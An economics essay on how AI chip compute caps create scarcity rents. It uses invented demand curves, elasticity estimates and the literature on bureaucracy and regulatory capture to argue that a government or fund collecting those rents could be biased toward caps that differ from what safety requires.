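# Fiscal dependence on AI chip rents and the setting of compute caps

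## Caps on AI chips and the rents they create

A compute cap is a binding limit on AI computing capacity, most simply on the number of AI chips that companies may make or install. If the cap keeps supply below demand, chips sell for more than they cost to make, and someone keeps the difference. A government or an international body might reasonably want that money for the public. It would then have a financial interest in the level of the cap, which could lead it to set a different level from the one safety requires.

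An AI chip is a processor specialized for machine learning, which consists largely of multiplying and adding huge arrays of numbers. Developers use these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a long computation, and then to run it for users, which is called inference. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is a common reference point. It performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at a precision common in AI work, and it cost roughly $30,000 in 2025.

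Some people who want to limit the supply of such chips fear that humanity will lose control of AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival. They argue that developers are not on track to make such systems safe, and that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous. They would prefer to limit what AI can do, but nobody can measure that before training, so they propose limiting the computation that goes into it. Others would welcome a slowdown for everyday reasons such as jobs or electricity use. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of Americans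 called AI development too fast.

Limiting chips is a convenient way to cap compute because chips are expensive, frontier training takes thousands of them, and few firms can produce them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced logic chips inside them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

Still, capping chips is an imperfect way to limit AI performance, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, six million chips can do after one year what would have taken eighteen million at the start. Scarcity may speed this up. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American export limits pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek toward more efficient models.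 A fixed cap therefore becomes less restrictive over time. Keeping it equally strict requires repeated revisions, and money could influence each one.

### What a cap could count

A cap could limit the number of chips made each year, the number installed in data centers, or the computing operations used in a single training run. Which of these it limits largely determines whether it creates any rent. A limit per training run lets chipmakers sell as many chips as they like, and it may even lower the price, since developers barred from the largest runs have less use for the largest clusters. A limit on production makes both new and used chips scarce, because used chips can do some of the same work. A limit on installed chips makes the right to operate a chip scarce.

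*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists production caps in only two. One is from MIRI. In the other, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose that governments allot production quotas to chip manufacturers under license. Their models are the quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs and the output targets of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. OPEC is an awkward model for a safety measure because its members depend on revenue from the oil whose output they limit. The plan includes no auction or charge for the quotas, so manufacturers would keep any increase in price that the shortage caused.

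### Two treaty drafts and their provisions on money

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses "compute cap" to mean a limit on the computation used to develop a single AI system. States would ban systems whose development took more than 10²⁴ operations and regulate those above 10²¹. They would also report large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft does not limit how many chips they could make or own, so it would create no chip rents. A conference of the member states would review the ban's threshold at least once a year, and a future international agency would take over adjusting it. The draft contains no budget for that agency, no fees and no compensation for companies. Article VII commits the members only to work in good faith toward sharing the benefits of safe AI.

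The full text of MIRI's agreement, from November 2025, regulates hardware much more extensively. It also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. A hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ threshold. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to where it is installed, and production would stop wherever they could not. Article VI also lets the agreement's Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year, to keep any country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and racing ahead. The limit should still allow the replacement of aging chips and "modest expansion for approved applications."

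The members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would fund the agency's regular budget through dues, on a scale they set themselves. The Council also adopts the budget and would decide the production limit by consensus. The articles on chips contain no levy and leave the chips in private hands. An agency funded by dues neither gains nor loses when the number of permitted chips changes, which removes one way money could influence the cap. The gap between the chips' price and their cost would remain, and would go to the firms that design, make or own them and partly, through ordinary corporate taxes, to governments on the Council.

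### The rent and who keeps it

Scarcity rent is the gap between a chip's price under a cap and its cost of production, multiplied by the number of chips sold. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $10,000 to make, including an ordinary return on the maker's investment, and that buyers would take ten million a year at that price. If a cap limits sales to six million, buyers bid up the price until demand falls to that number, say at $30,000. The rent is then $20,000 a chip, or $120 billion a year. In the real market, a chip designer with few rivals can hold its price above cost even without a cap, so part of the gap comes from market power.

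The rent lasts only while the cap binds. In the theoretical model in Song's *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), the rent on a fixed stock of computing hardware dwindles to almost nothing if demand for its output is also fixed and technical progress keeps raising what the hardware can do. The rent persists if a hard limit on computing output continues to bind. Under a cap on the number of chips, the rent could dwindle if software improved faster than demand for AI grew, which is a risk for anyone planning to depend on the revenue.

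By default, the rent goes to whoever holds the scarce quotas, permits or chips. Chipmakers receive it if production quotas are free, and data-center owners receive much of it if permits to operate chips are free. Firms that bought chips before the cap also gain, because they can rent them out at the new, higher price.

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal is an example of this default, although their aims are efficiency and lower emissions, with safety as a side benefit. They would cap the power that companies use for inference but not for training. Each company would receive free allowances equal to A = O × B × C, where O is the number of operations it runs, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is a factor that the regulator can raise or lower. Because allowances grow with a company's own output, the total is not firmly fixed. Companies could sell unused allowances. The allowances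 are free because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would otherwise move abroad.

In their model, a company chooses a number of operations x, which cost a each, and its AI's errors shrink in proportion to 1/x^k, where k measures how quickly extra computation helps. Without a cap, its best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Once allowances trade at a price b per operation, each operation costs the company a + b, because it must either buy the right to run it or forgo selling that right. The best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and an allowance price three times the running cost, the company halves its use. An allowance for F operations is worth b × F to the company. This is scarcity rent, none of which goes to the public, and if F is large enough, the company ends up better off than it was without the cap.

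### Ways to collect the rent

Authorities that wanted the money could auction permits that each allow the holder to make or run a set amount of capped capacity. In the example, chipmakers would bid up to $20,000 for the right to make one chip if enough of them competed. Because Nvidia designs most AI chips, it might be wiser to let chip buyers bid instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) includes state-issued compute permits in its survey of policies for spreading the gains from AI more evenly.

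A fixed fee per chip is simpler, since the collector only has to count chips. But if the fee exceeds the gap between price and cost, it holds sales below the cap. A percentage charge on sales, like the US charge on chip sales to China, falls on the cost of a chip as well as on the rent. If a chip costs $10,000 and sells for $12,000, a 25 percent charge takes $3,000, which is more than the $2,000 rent.

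A tax on excess profit, meaning profit above an ordinary return, targets the rent itself. It requires the authorities to know chipmakers' true costs, which the companies would have good reason to overstate. Growiec and colleagues warn that, without international cooperation, technology companies would escape taxes on capital through tax havens and creative transfers between their subsidiaries. An excess-profit tax would face the same problem. Their survey covers taxes on compute, robots, energy and AI-generated text, among others, but not a tax on chipmakers' excess profit.

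These charges differ in their levy base, the quantity to which the rate applies, so they respond differently when the market changes. The table applies them, at illustrative rates, to the example and then to a year when stronger demand raises the price to $40,000 under the same cap of six million chips.

| Charge | Levy base | Income at a price of $30,000 | Income at a price of $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
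| Permit auction with full competition | The rent, through the bids | $120 billion | $180 billion |
| Fee of $20,000 per chip | Number of chips | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| 25 percent of sales | Sales revenue | $45 billion | $60 billion |
| 80 percent tax on excess profit | The rent | $96 billion | $144 billion |

### The worry

Fiscal dependence is reliance on an income that would be hard to replace and that varies with a decision the recipient can influence. Chip rents could meet both conditions. Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI comes to perform all essential tasks, the share of income that goes to physical capital, such as compute and robots, will approach 100% and labor's share will approach zero. A state in that position would have little else to tax. If the cap in the example rose from six million chips to eight million and the price settled at $20,000, the rent would fall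 from $120 billion to $80 billion. With a different pattern of demand or a different levy base, the state might instead gain from allowing more chips. Either way, if the office that sets the cap also spends the proceeds, or answers to people who do, it may choose the cap that raises the most money over the one that the evidence on AI risk supports, and this could happen without anyone openly arguing for it.

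No one can observe this yet, because there is no global cap on AI chips and no chip fund, meaning a public body that depends on chip rents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage," and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In September 2026, President Trump rejected an industry proposal to slow frontier AI, saying America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). The evidence must therefore come from partial cases, such as the US charge on chip sales to China, and from other fields where governments earn income from something they also restrict, including tobacco, alcohol, carbon emissions and tuna fishing.

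## The cap that raises the most money and the cap that safety requires

Whether chip money favors a looser cap or a tighter one depends mainly on how strict the cap already is and how much buyers cut back when the price rises. A small invented market makes this exact. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 to make, and the price buyers will pay is

P = 100 − 5Q

where P is in thousands of dollars and Q is the number of chips sold each year, in millions. Without a cap, competition would push the price down to cost, and buyers would take 16 million chips. Under a cap of Q million, each chip sells for 80 − 5Q more than it costs. The scarcity rent, in billions of dollars a year, is therefore

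R = (80 − 5Q) × Q

Assume that a permit auction brings all of it to a chip fund. Each extra chip that the cap allows earns some rent, but it also lowers the price of all the others. The rent changes at a rate of 80 − 10Q per million chips, so it rises until the cap reaches 8 million and falls after that. At 8 million, a chip sells for $60,000 and the rent is $320 billion. This is the revenue-maximizing cap. (The money that a government can raise by printing currency has a similar peak, at some rate of inflation.)

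The safety-relevant cap is the one that a cap-setter would choose from the best evidence on AI risk, ignoring revenue. Suppose it is 4 million chips. The price is then $80,000 per chip and the rent is $240 billion a year, so the fund would gain $80 billion a year if the cap doubled. Now suppose the evidence supports 12 million. The price is $40,000 and the rent is still $240 billion, but the fund would gain $80 billion a year if the cap fell by a third. The extra revenue is an incentive to allow more chips than are safe in the first case, and to withhold 4 million chips that people could have used safely in the second. A cap-setter who withheld those chips for revenue could easily pass it off as caution.

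The two caps could both be 8 million, but only by coincidence, because the cap that raises the most money depends on production costs and buyers' budgets, while the cap that safety requires depends on what AI systems might do.

The case for tightening also assumes that chipmakers compete. A single seller would choose to sell 8 million chips even without a cap, because that maximizes its profit, so a cap of 12 million would change nothing. Only caps below 8 million would bind, and loosening any of them toward 8 million would raise more money. Nvidia has rivals, but the closer it comes to being a single seller, the more likely it is that chip revenue gives the government a reason to avoid a strict cap.

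### How the levy base moves the target

A government might well collect something other than the whole rent, such as a fixed fee per chip. A fee of $10,000 raises sellers' costs to $30,000 per chip, and at that price buyers would take 14 million chips without a cap. Up to that number, each extra chip the cap allows brings in another $10,000, whatever happens to the price. The government's revenue therefore peaks at $140 billion, where the cap stops binding, so it would have no financial reason to set a cap.

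A 25 percent charge on sales brings in a quarter of P × Q, which peaks at $125 billion under a cap of 10 million chips. Beyond 8 million, an extra chip adds less to sales revenue than the $20,000 it costs to make, so the rent falls. But the chipmaker bears that cost, so the collector still gains as long as sales revenue keeps rising.

| Cap (million chips a year) | Auction that collects all the rent | Fee of $10,000 per chip | 25 percent of sales |
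|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $240 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 8 | $320 billion | $80 billion | $120 billion |
| 10 | $300 billion | $100 billion | $125 billion |
| 12 | $240 billion | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| 14 | $140 billion | $140 billion | $105 billion |

If safety requires a cap of 12 million, the levy base determines whether the collector gains from a tighter or a looser cap. A fund financed by auctions gains by tightening to 8 million and one financed by fees gains by loosening to 14 million, while a charge on sales gives its collector only a slight incentive to tighten. If safety requires a cap of 4 million, all three collectors gain from a looser one. Raising it to 5 million brings in another $35 billion from the auction, about $14 billion from the charge on sales and $10 billion from the fee. Because the gains differ this much, the choice of levy base could also serve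 as a remedy for these incentives.

A tax on excess profit takes the same share of the rent at every cap, so its revenue peaks at a cap of 8 million, as auction revenue does. Revenue from ordinary corporate taxes on chipmakers would peak at roughly the same cap. A government can therefore have a financial interest in the cap without a special levy on chips.

### Elasticity and the direction of the pressure

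Real demand need not follow a straight line. The price elasticity of demand can be used for a demand curve of any shape. It is the percentage by which the quantity bought falls when the price rises by one percent. In the invented market, the elasticity is 4 under a cap of 4 million, 1.5 under a cap of 8 million and about 0.67 under a cap of 12 million.

Suppose a cap-setter allows one percent more chips. Each new chip earns the gap between price and cost, but the price of every chip falls by one percent divided by the elasticity. The gain is larger than the loss if

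elasticity × (P − cost) / P > 1

At a cap of 4 million, the elasticity of demand is 4 and rent is three quarters of the price. Their product is 3, which is above 1, so loosening the cap would raise more money. At 12 million, the elasticity is about 0.67 and rent is half the price, so the product is about 0.33 and tightening would raise more money. The product equals 1 at 8 million, where the cap raises the most. This test works for demand of any shape, but it requires the elasticity at the price the cap would create, which may be far above any price that chips have sold for.

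If the elasticity is the same at every price, call it e, the test gives a simple rule. When e is greater than 1, the price that raises the most rent is

P = cost × e / (e − 1)

With an elasticity of 3, the revenue-maximizing price is one and a half times the cost, or $30,000 in the example. It rises to $40,000 at an elasticity of 2, $60,000 at 1.5, and $220,000 at 1.1. The revenue-maximizing cap is 30 percent of uncapped sales at an elasticity of 3, 25 percent at 2, and 7 percent at 1.1. It never exceeds about 37 percent, however strongly buyers respond to price, compared with half under straight-line demand.

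When e is 1 or less, the rent keeps rising as the cap tightens, so no price maximizes it. Cutting the number of chips raises the price so much that buyers spend at least as much in total, while chipmakers spend less on production. At a high enough price, buyers would run out of money or find substitutes, but until then a fund that collects the rent would gain from every further cut.

If the price elasticity of demand is above 1, buyers spend more in total when the price falls, so the collector of a charge on sales gains from every extra chip until the cap stops binding. A tighter cap raises more money only if the elasticity is below 1.

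### Estimates of how buyers respond

Most recent estimates concern AI services, not chips, and several use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Customers pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied companies that serve open-source models, which anyone can run, at different prices. Across models, a one percent higher price went with 0.55 percent less use, an elasticity of 0.55. That figure understates the response to price because better models tend to cost more. When they compared companies offering the same model on the same day, and allowed for lasting differences between the companies, the elasticity was 1.11.

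Even this figure is a poor guide to the effects of a chip cap. Customers who leave one company can buy the identical model from another, and OpenRouter's software sometimes switches them automatically. A chip cap would raise costs for all the companies at once, so Demirer and colleagues expect a substantially smaller elasticity for the market as a whole in the short run. They say it could be larger over several years, because firms take time to work out how to use AI.

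Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version of a model. That is hard to reconcile with how companies set prices, because a developer facing such weak competition could charge more, lose few customers and increase its profit. The researchers also inferred values from 1.4 to about 2 from developers' profit margins and from how prices vary with quality. They had no price experiment to show which estimate is right, and the higher values, like the first estimate, reflect customers' ability to switch between models.

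The lowest figure comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity below 0.1. This is a simple correlation, so it does not separate the effect of price from the effect of model quality.

A discount in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, the prices of two new OpenAI models fell by as much as 60 percent for Terra and 90 percent for Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, enough to increase total spending on each. Use of a third model, Sol, rose by only about 11 percent at full price. But roughly three quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. Both were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use might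 have grown quickly anyway. Their use was 38 percent higher in the six days after the discounts ended than during them.

*Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, considers the market as a whole. Token prices fell by 40 percent between the end of June and mid-August 2026. In July, AI spending per employee rose by almost half among the heaviest-spending one percent of firms, but by only 9 percent at the median firm. Flight reads this as a tentative sign that the elasticity of demand is above 1, but concedes that good data on prices and quantities are scarce. New and better models could have produced the same pattern even if prices had not fallen.

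Some researchers simply assume an elasticity for their models. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), for example, assumes 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, based on studies of internet services.

Converting the elasticity of demand for tokens into one for chips adds another uncertainty. Suppose chips account for half the cost of a token. If chip prices rise by 10 percent, token prices rise by 5 percent, and an elasticity of 1.11 for tokens becomes about 0.55 for chips. But companies can respond to expensive chips by writing more efficient software, which makes demand for chips more elastic. Developers also buy chips to train models, and it is hard to infer from token sales how much training they would give up if chip prices rose.

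The estimated and assumed elasticities range from below 0.1 to about 2, and the theory's answer changes at 1. At an elasticity of 2, a fund that collects the rent would raise the most money with a cap at a quarter of the uncapped number of chips. At 1.11, it would raise the most when chips sold for ten times their cost, and at 0.7 it would raise more with every further cut in the number of chips. Nobody can yet predict from these numbers whether reliance on chip money would raise or lower a given cap.

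### A cap-setter who values both money and safety

A real cap-setter would probably not choose a cap for revenue alone. Suppose the safety-relevant cap is 4 million, and the cap-setter chooses Q to make this as large as possible:

w × R − k × (Q − 4)²

Here w is the weight that the cap-setter gives to a dollar of rent, and k measures how seriously it takes a departure from the safety-relevant cap. In the original market, with k = 5, the best choice is

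Q = (8w + 4) / (w + 1)

This is a weighted average of the revenue-maximizing cap and the safety-relevant one. A cap-setter with w = 1 chooses 6 million chips, halfway between them. One with w = 0.25, who cares much more about safety, chooses 4.8 million. That cap raises about $29 billion in extra rent but still allows 800,000 more chips each year than the evidence supports. If the safety-relevant cap were 12 million, the same two cap-setters would choose 10 million and 11.2 million, respectively.

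In this model, any weight on money raises the cap above 4 million, because the squared term treats a small excess as nearly harmless, while the first extra chips earn money at a rate of $40 billion per million. A cap-setter might instead count every extra million chips as equally bad, say as bad as losing $20 billion. It would then stay at 4 million as long as w was below 0.5, and at w = 1 it would again choose 6 million. A modest interest in revenue may therefore do no harm if the cap-setter regards even a small excess as serious.

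### Growing demand and better algorithms

Demand for AI chips has been growing fast, which increases the revenue to be gained by raising the cap. Suppose buyers' willingness to pay rises to P = 180 − 5Q while the cost of a chip stays at $20,000. The rent is now (160 − 5Q) × Q. The revenue-maximizing cap moves from 8 million to 16 million chips, where the rent is $1,280 billion. At the old cap of 4 million, it is $560 billion. Raising the cap from 4 million to the revenue-maximizing level would now bring in an extra $720 billion a year, compared with $80 billion before demand grew.

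The cap-setter with w = 0.25 would now choose 6.4 million chips instead of 4.8 million, and the one with w = 1 would choose 10 million instead of 6 million. Both care about safety as much as before, but the fund now has more to gain from a higher cap. It would not be short of money at the old cap, since its income there has more than doubled.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of demand curve for tokens. The price buyers will pay is ωf(q) − δt, where t is the number of tokens sold, q is the model's quality, f(q) rises with q, and ω and δ are constants. A better model raises this price by the same amount at every quantity, as the move from 100 to 180 does here. In at least one part of the market, actual growth has been much faster than in the example. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024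 to 164 trillion in October 2026, though part of that growth reflects OpenRouter's own rising popularity.

Better algorithms complicate matters because they affect both caps. Let A be the amount of AI output that one chip can produce. If A triples, each chip does three times the work, but the extra output also lowers the price of AI services. Suppose chips are the only cost of those services and the demand for them has a constant elasticity e. Under a fixed cap, the price of a chip is then proportional to

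A^(1 − 1/e)

With an elasticity of 2, tripling A raises the price of a chip by 73 percent, because cheaper AI brings in enough new uses to increase demand for chips. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently increases the total demand for it. With an elasticity of 1, the price does not change, and with 0.5 it falls by two-thirds. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, from July 2026, fits the first case. It describes software work that cut the cost of serving a model by 20 percent, but argues that meeting demand will still take more computing capacity as well as more productive capacity.

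The safe number of chips moves the other way. If the danger depends on the total AI work that the world's chips can do, tripling the work each chip can do cuts the safe number to a third. The estimate of algorithmic progress cited by Scher and colleagues implies that this tripling takes a single year, so a safety cap of 12 million chips would have to fall to 4 million a year later.

This example combines the two effects. In the first year, demand is P = 100 − 5Q and the safety-relevant cap is 12 million, but a fund that collects the rent would prefer a tighter cap of 8 million. In the second year, demand is P = 180 − 5Q and the safety-relevant cap falls to 4 million, while the fund would now prefer 16 million. Even if the cap-setter leaves the cap at 12 million, the rent is $1,200 billion, more than twice what the fund would receive at 4 million. Each month of delay in tightening would therefore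 be worth more than $50 billion to the fund.

If demand for AI services is inelastic, better algorithms could instead make chips less valuable, as in Song's model. Suppose demand drops to P = 60 − 5Q. The revenue-maximizing cap falls to 4 million, which is also the new safety-relevant cap, so the two no longer conflict. But the rent at that cap is only $80 billion, and a government that had built its budget around $240 billion would have to find the other $160 billion elsewhere.

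### New chips and the installed stock

So far, all the income has come from sales of new chips, but an authority could also charge owners for running chips already in data centers, which keep working for years. Large technology companies write off their servers over five to six years, according to company filings cited by Zhang and colleagues, but investors dispute whether the chips stay valuable for that long.

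A tighter cap can reduce income from new chip sales but increase income from the installed stock. In another invented case, 34 million older chips remain in use, and each installed chip earns its owner 30 − 0.5S thousand dollars a year, where S is the number of installed chips in millions. A cap of 6 million new chips brings the stock to 40 million, and each chip earns $10,000. A cap of 4 million brings it to 38 million, and each chip earns $11,000. Tightening the cap from 6 million to 4 million lowers the revenue from a $10,000 fee per new chip from $60 billion to $40 billion, but raises the revenue from a 25 percent charge on owners' earnings from $100 billion to $104.5 billion. An agency funded by the fee would therefore want the looser cap, and one funded by the charge would want the tighter one.

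The contrast is starker under a complete halt to production, which would end income from new sales at once. The 34 million remaining chips would earn $13,000 each, and the charge on them would bring in $110.5 billion, more than before the halt. As chips wore out, that income would rise to a peak of $112.5 billion, when 30 million were left, and then fall. An agency funded this way could support a pause for a few years before it began to lose money.

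Scarcity has already raised earnings from installed chips without any cap. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or about $5,700 more a year for a chip rented around the clock. These earnings can also fall quickly. Flight cites prices derived from the prediction market Kalshi, which show that the spot price of H100 computing fell by 41 percent from its peak in May 2026 before partly recovering. Anyone who relied on revenue from a charge on installed chips would face swings of this size even if the cap never changed.

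Because chips last for years, buyers also care about future caps. In the original market, a chip sells for $80,000 under a cap of 4 million. Suppose it lasts five years and is worth $16,000 a year to its owner. If buyers expect a looser cap to reduce that to $12,000 after the first year, they will pay only $64,000, ignoring interest, and the rent on 4 million chips drops from $240 billion to $176 billion. A fund that sells permits therefore benefits from a believable promise to keep the cap tight. Once it has sold them, it may benefit from breaking the promise and selling more, at the expense of early buyers.

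### When the safe cap is a range

One objection is that evidence on AI risk will never show that the cap should be exactly 4 million chips. At best, it might support a range, say from 3 million to 6 million. If every cap in that range is equally defensible, there seems to be nothing wrong with choosing the one that raises the most money.

In the original market, that would be 6 million, where the rent is $300 billion, compared with $195 billion at 3 million. If the range were 6 million to 10 million instead, it would include the revenue-maximizing cap of 8 million, and the fund could collect the maximum rent without leaving the range. Money and safety would then no longer conflict, at least until demand or algorithms changed.

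But a range usually means that people are uncertain where the danger begins, so a higher cap within it is riskier than a lower one. Suppose the true limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 3 million and 6 million. A cap of 3 million is certain to be safe. A cap of 4 million has a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit, a cap of 5 million has a two-in-three chance, and a cap of 6 million is almost certain to exceed it. Raising the cap from 3 million to 6 million would bring in an extra $105 billion a year, but it would also make exceeding the limit almost certain. A cap-setter who took the uncertainty seriously would choose a cap near the bottom of the range if exceeding the limit could be catastrophic, or a higher one if the benefits lost by having fewer chips were large compared with the harm.

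A small interest in money can have more influence when a range of caps seems equally safe. If safety required a single cap of 4 million chips and k = 5, a cap-setter with w = 0.01 would allow only about 40,000 extra chips. If the same cap-setter believed that every cap from 3 million to 6 million was equally safe, it would choose 6 million, because raising the cap within that range would bring in more money with no perceived loss of safety.

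## How a stake in the money could change the cap

Whether a real cap-setter would give money any weight depends on who receives the chip rents and how far they rely on them.

Fiscal dependence has four parts: how much of the recipient's budget comes from chip income, how hard that income would be to replace, what commitments have already been made against it, and how much influence the recipient has over the cap. In the original invented market, cutting the cap from 6 million chips to 4 million lowers the rent from $300 billion to $240 billion. A state that gets 5 percent of its revenue from the rent would lose 1 percent of its total revenue, which it could probably recover from other taxes. A chip fund with no other income would lose 20 percent of its revenue.

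The loss is proportionally larger if the fund has spending commitments. If it has promised $210 billion a year to pensioners and lenders, the same cut reduces the money it is free to spend from $90 billion to $30 billion. Its managers might then fight a change that a fund without commitments could absorb. This would affect safety only if the managers had some influence over the cap. Otherwise it would just be a budget problem.

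### Bribery, capture and taxes on harm

Chip rents could influence a decision on the compute cap without anyone being bribed, even if the rents were lawful, public and well spent. *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (Thompson, 2018) reviews theories of a similar problem, in which an institution benefits from a practice that also undermines it. This can happen without anyone having a corrupt motive. One example is the Keating Five, US senators who improperly intervened in a regulatory process for Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan entrepreneur who had contributed to their campaigns. Raising campaign money and helping constituents are both normal parts of a senator's job. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calls this kind of influence "dependence corruption" and, according to the University of Chicago Magazine, considers it neither illegal nor necessarily unethical.

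A chip fund could be an even milder case, since its staff might follow every procedure and merely favor the estimates that bring in money. The philosopher Seumas Miller, whose work Thompson discusses, would call damage without any corrupt motive "corrosion" rather than corruption.

Regulatory capture benefits the regulated industry, whereas fiscal dependence can work against it. People now identify the idea of capture with Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture." Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it to suit themselves. In the early 1930s, for example, American railroads used state rules to hold back trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only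 one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railroad. With fiscal dependence, a permit auction might leave chipmakers with none of the rent, and the fund that received it could still want fewer chips than safety allows.

The English economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the harm it does to others. If each chip did $60,000 of harm, a $60,000 tax would raise the price to $80,000 and reduce sales to 4 million, bringing in $240 billion a year, the same as an auction under a cap of 4 million. But a $40,000 tax would bring in the most money, so a government following Pigou's rule could still collect another $80 billion a year by concluding that chips do a third less harm.

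### The argument

The case for expecting money to move the cap has five premises:

1. The cap binds, and the public collects the rent.
2. The collector's budget varies with the cap.
3. The collector, or those it pays, can influence the cap.
4. The safe level is uncertain enough that people can defend a biased choice.
5. Nothing stronger pushes back.

### Who would collect the rent

Stigler's account of American oil import quotas is a reason to doubt that governments would manage to collect chip rents. The quotas raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year, and the government gave the quotas to refineries for free. A tariff would have kept the profit for the treasury. Stigler argued that refiners preferred quotas even to a cash subsidy, because they would have had to share the cash with every new firm that entered the business.

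Chipmakers might likewise accept a cap only if they received free production quotas. The public's stake in the cap would then be smaller, because it would come through corporate taxes, and industry capture would be the bigger worry.

### Whether officials want larger budgets

If a fund is financed by chip rents, its income varies with the cap. A government could prevent this by taking the rents itself and paying the fund a fixed grant, but its own budget would then vary with the cap instead. It is less obvious that the fund's officials would care how much income it receives, but Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials care about their bureau's budget because their salaries, reputation, power and ease of management all grow with it. Even officials who mainly want to do good can do more of it with more money.

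In Niskanen's model, a bureau exchanges its whole output for a lump-sum budget. The legislature will pay up to what the whole output is worth, so the bureau can use the surplus from its most valuable work to pay for work that is worth less than it costs. In a numerical example, competing firms produce 100 units, a private monopoly produces 50 and a bureau produces about 167.

A fund that sells permits at a price per chip is in the monopoly's position, so it might hold chips back. An inspection agency with a lump-sum budget is more like Niskanen's bureau, and its managers might want more inspections than the cap requires, whatever the number of chips. In *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, Dunleavy (2019) finds that some early theorists of bureaucracy expected officials to supply too much, while others expected them to supply far too little in order to create scarcity rents.

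Niskanen conceded that the model was hard to test, and many have criticized it. Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, objected that such theories are vague about what officials want and assume that all agencies have the same hierarchical structure. In his alternative, called bureau-shaping, senior officials benefit mostly from the part of the budget that runs their own agency and much less from money they pass on, and many would rather do interesting work in a small agency close to power than manage a large one. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, politicians and reform in Whitehall*, drew on extensive interviews with senior British civil servants and judged this view a significant advance on budget maximization, though still flawed.

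Dunleavy's distinction matters for a chip fund. Suppose the fund collects $240 billion a year, spends $1 billion on its own operations and passes on the rest. A higher cap could bring in another $80 billion without increasing the operating budget. The fund's staff would then have little to gain, and the pressure to raise the cap would come from whoever received the other $239 billion.

### Whether the recipients could move the cap

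A small group whose members each have a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have a little. Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson and concluded that producers would usually defeat consumers (ProMarket, 2021). A few treasuries that each received billions from chips would have the same advantage over the public. Even if they had no vote on the cap, they could lobby those who did or pay for research supporting the level they preferred. But organized groups do not always win, and a retrospective on ProMarket criticizes Stigler for overclaiming.

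If one government collects the money and sets the cap, the revenue could influence the cap without anyone lobbying. In *The Power to Tax* (1980), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan modeled the state on a monopoly that raises as much revenue as its constitution allows. They thought this behavior could result from many separate decisions rather than from officials consciously pursuing revenue, much as a market can serve the public interest without any trader intending it. They meant the model more as a basis for designing rules than as a forecast, as people prepare for floods that are unlikely in any given year.

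The model's main weakness here is that it treats the state as a single actor. A real government might have a treasury that wants chip money and a safety office that does not care about it. Apolte (2007), in *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*, argues that Brennan and Buchanan's approach leaves unsolved the older problem that a government strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to confiscate it. Similarly, a government strong enough to enforce a chip cap may be strong enough to rewrite any rule that separates the cap from the money.

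### Whether a biased cap could pass as a safe one

A cap-setter who allowed 6 million chips could cite respectable estimates if the evidence supported any limit from 3 million to 6 million, but would have to defend an obvious breach if everyone knew that the limit was 4 million. Bias could also affect earlier decisions about which risk studies to commission or how long to wait for better data. Thompson observes that people involved in institutional corruption often do not recognize their part in it, because it is so close to their legitimate work.

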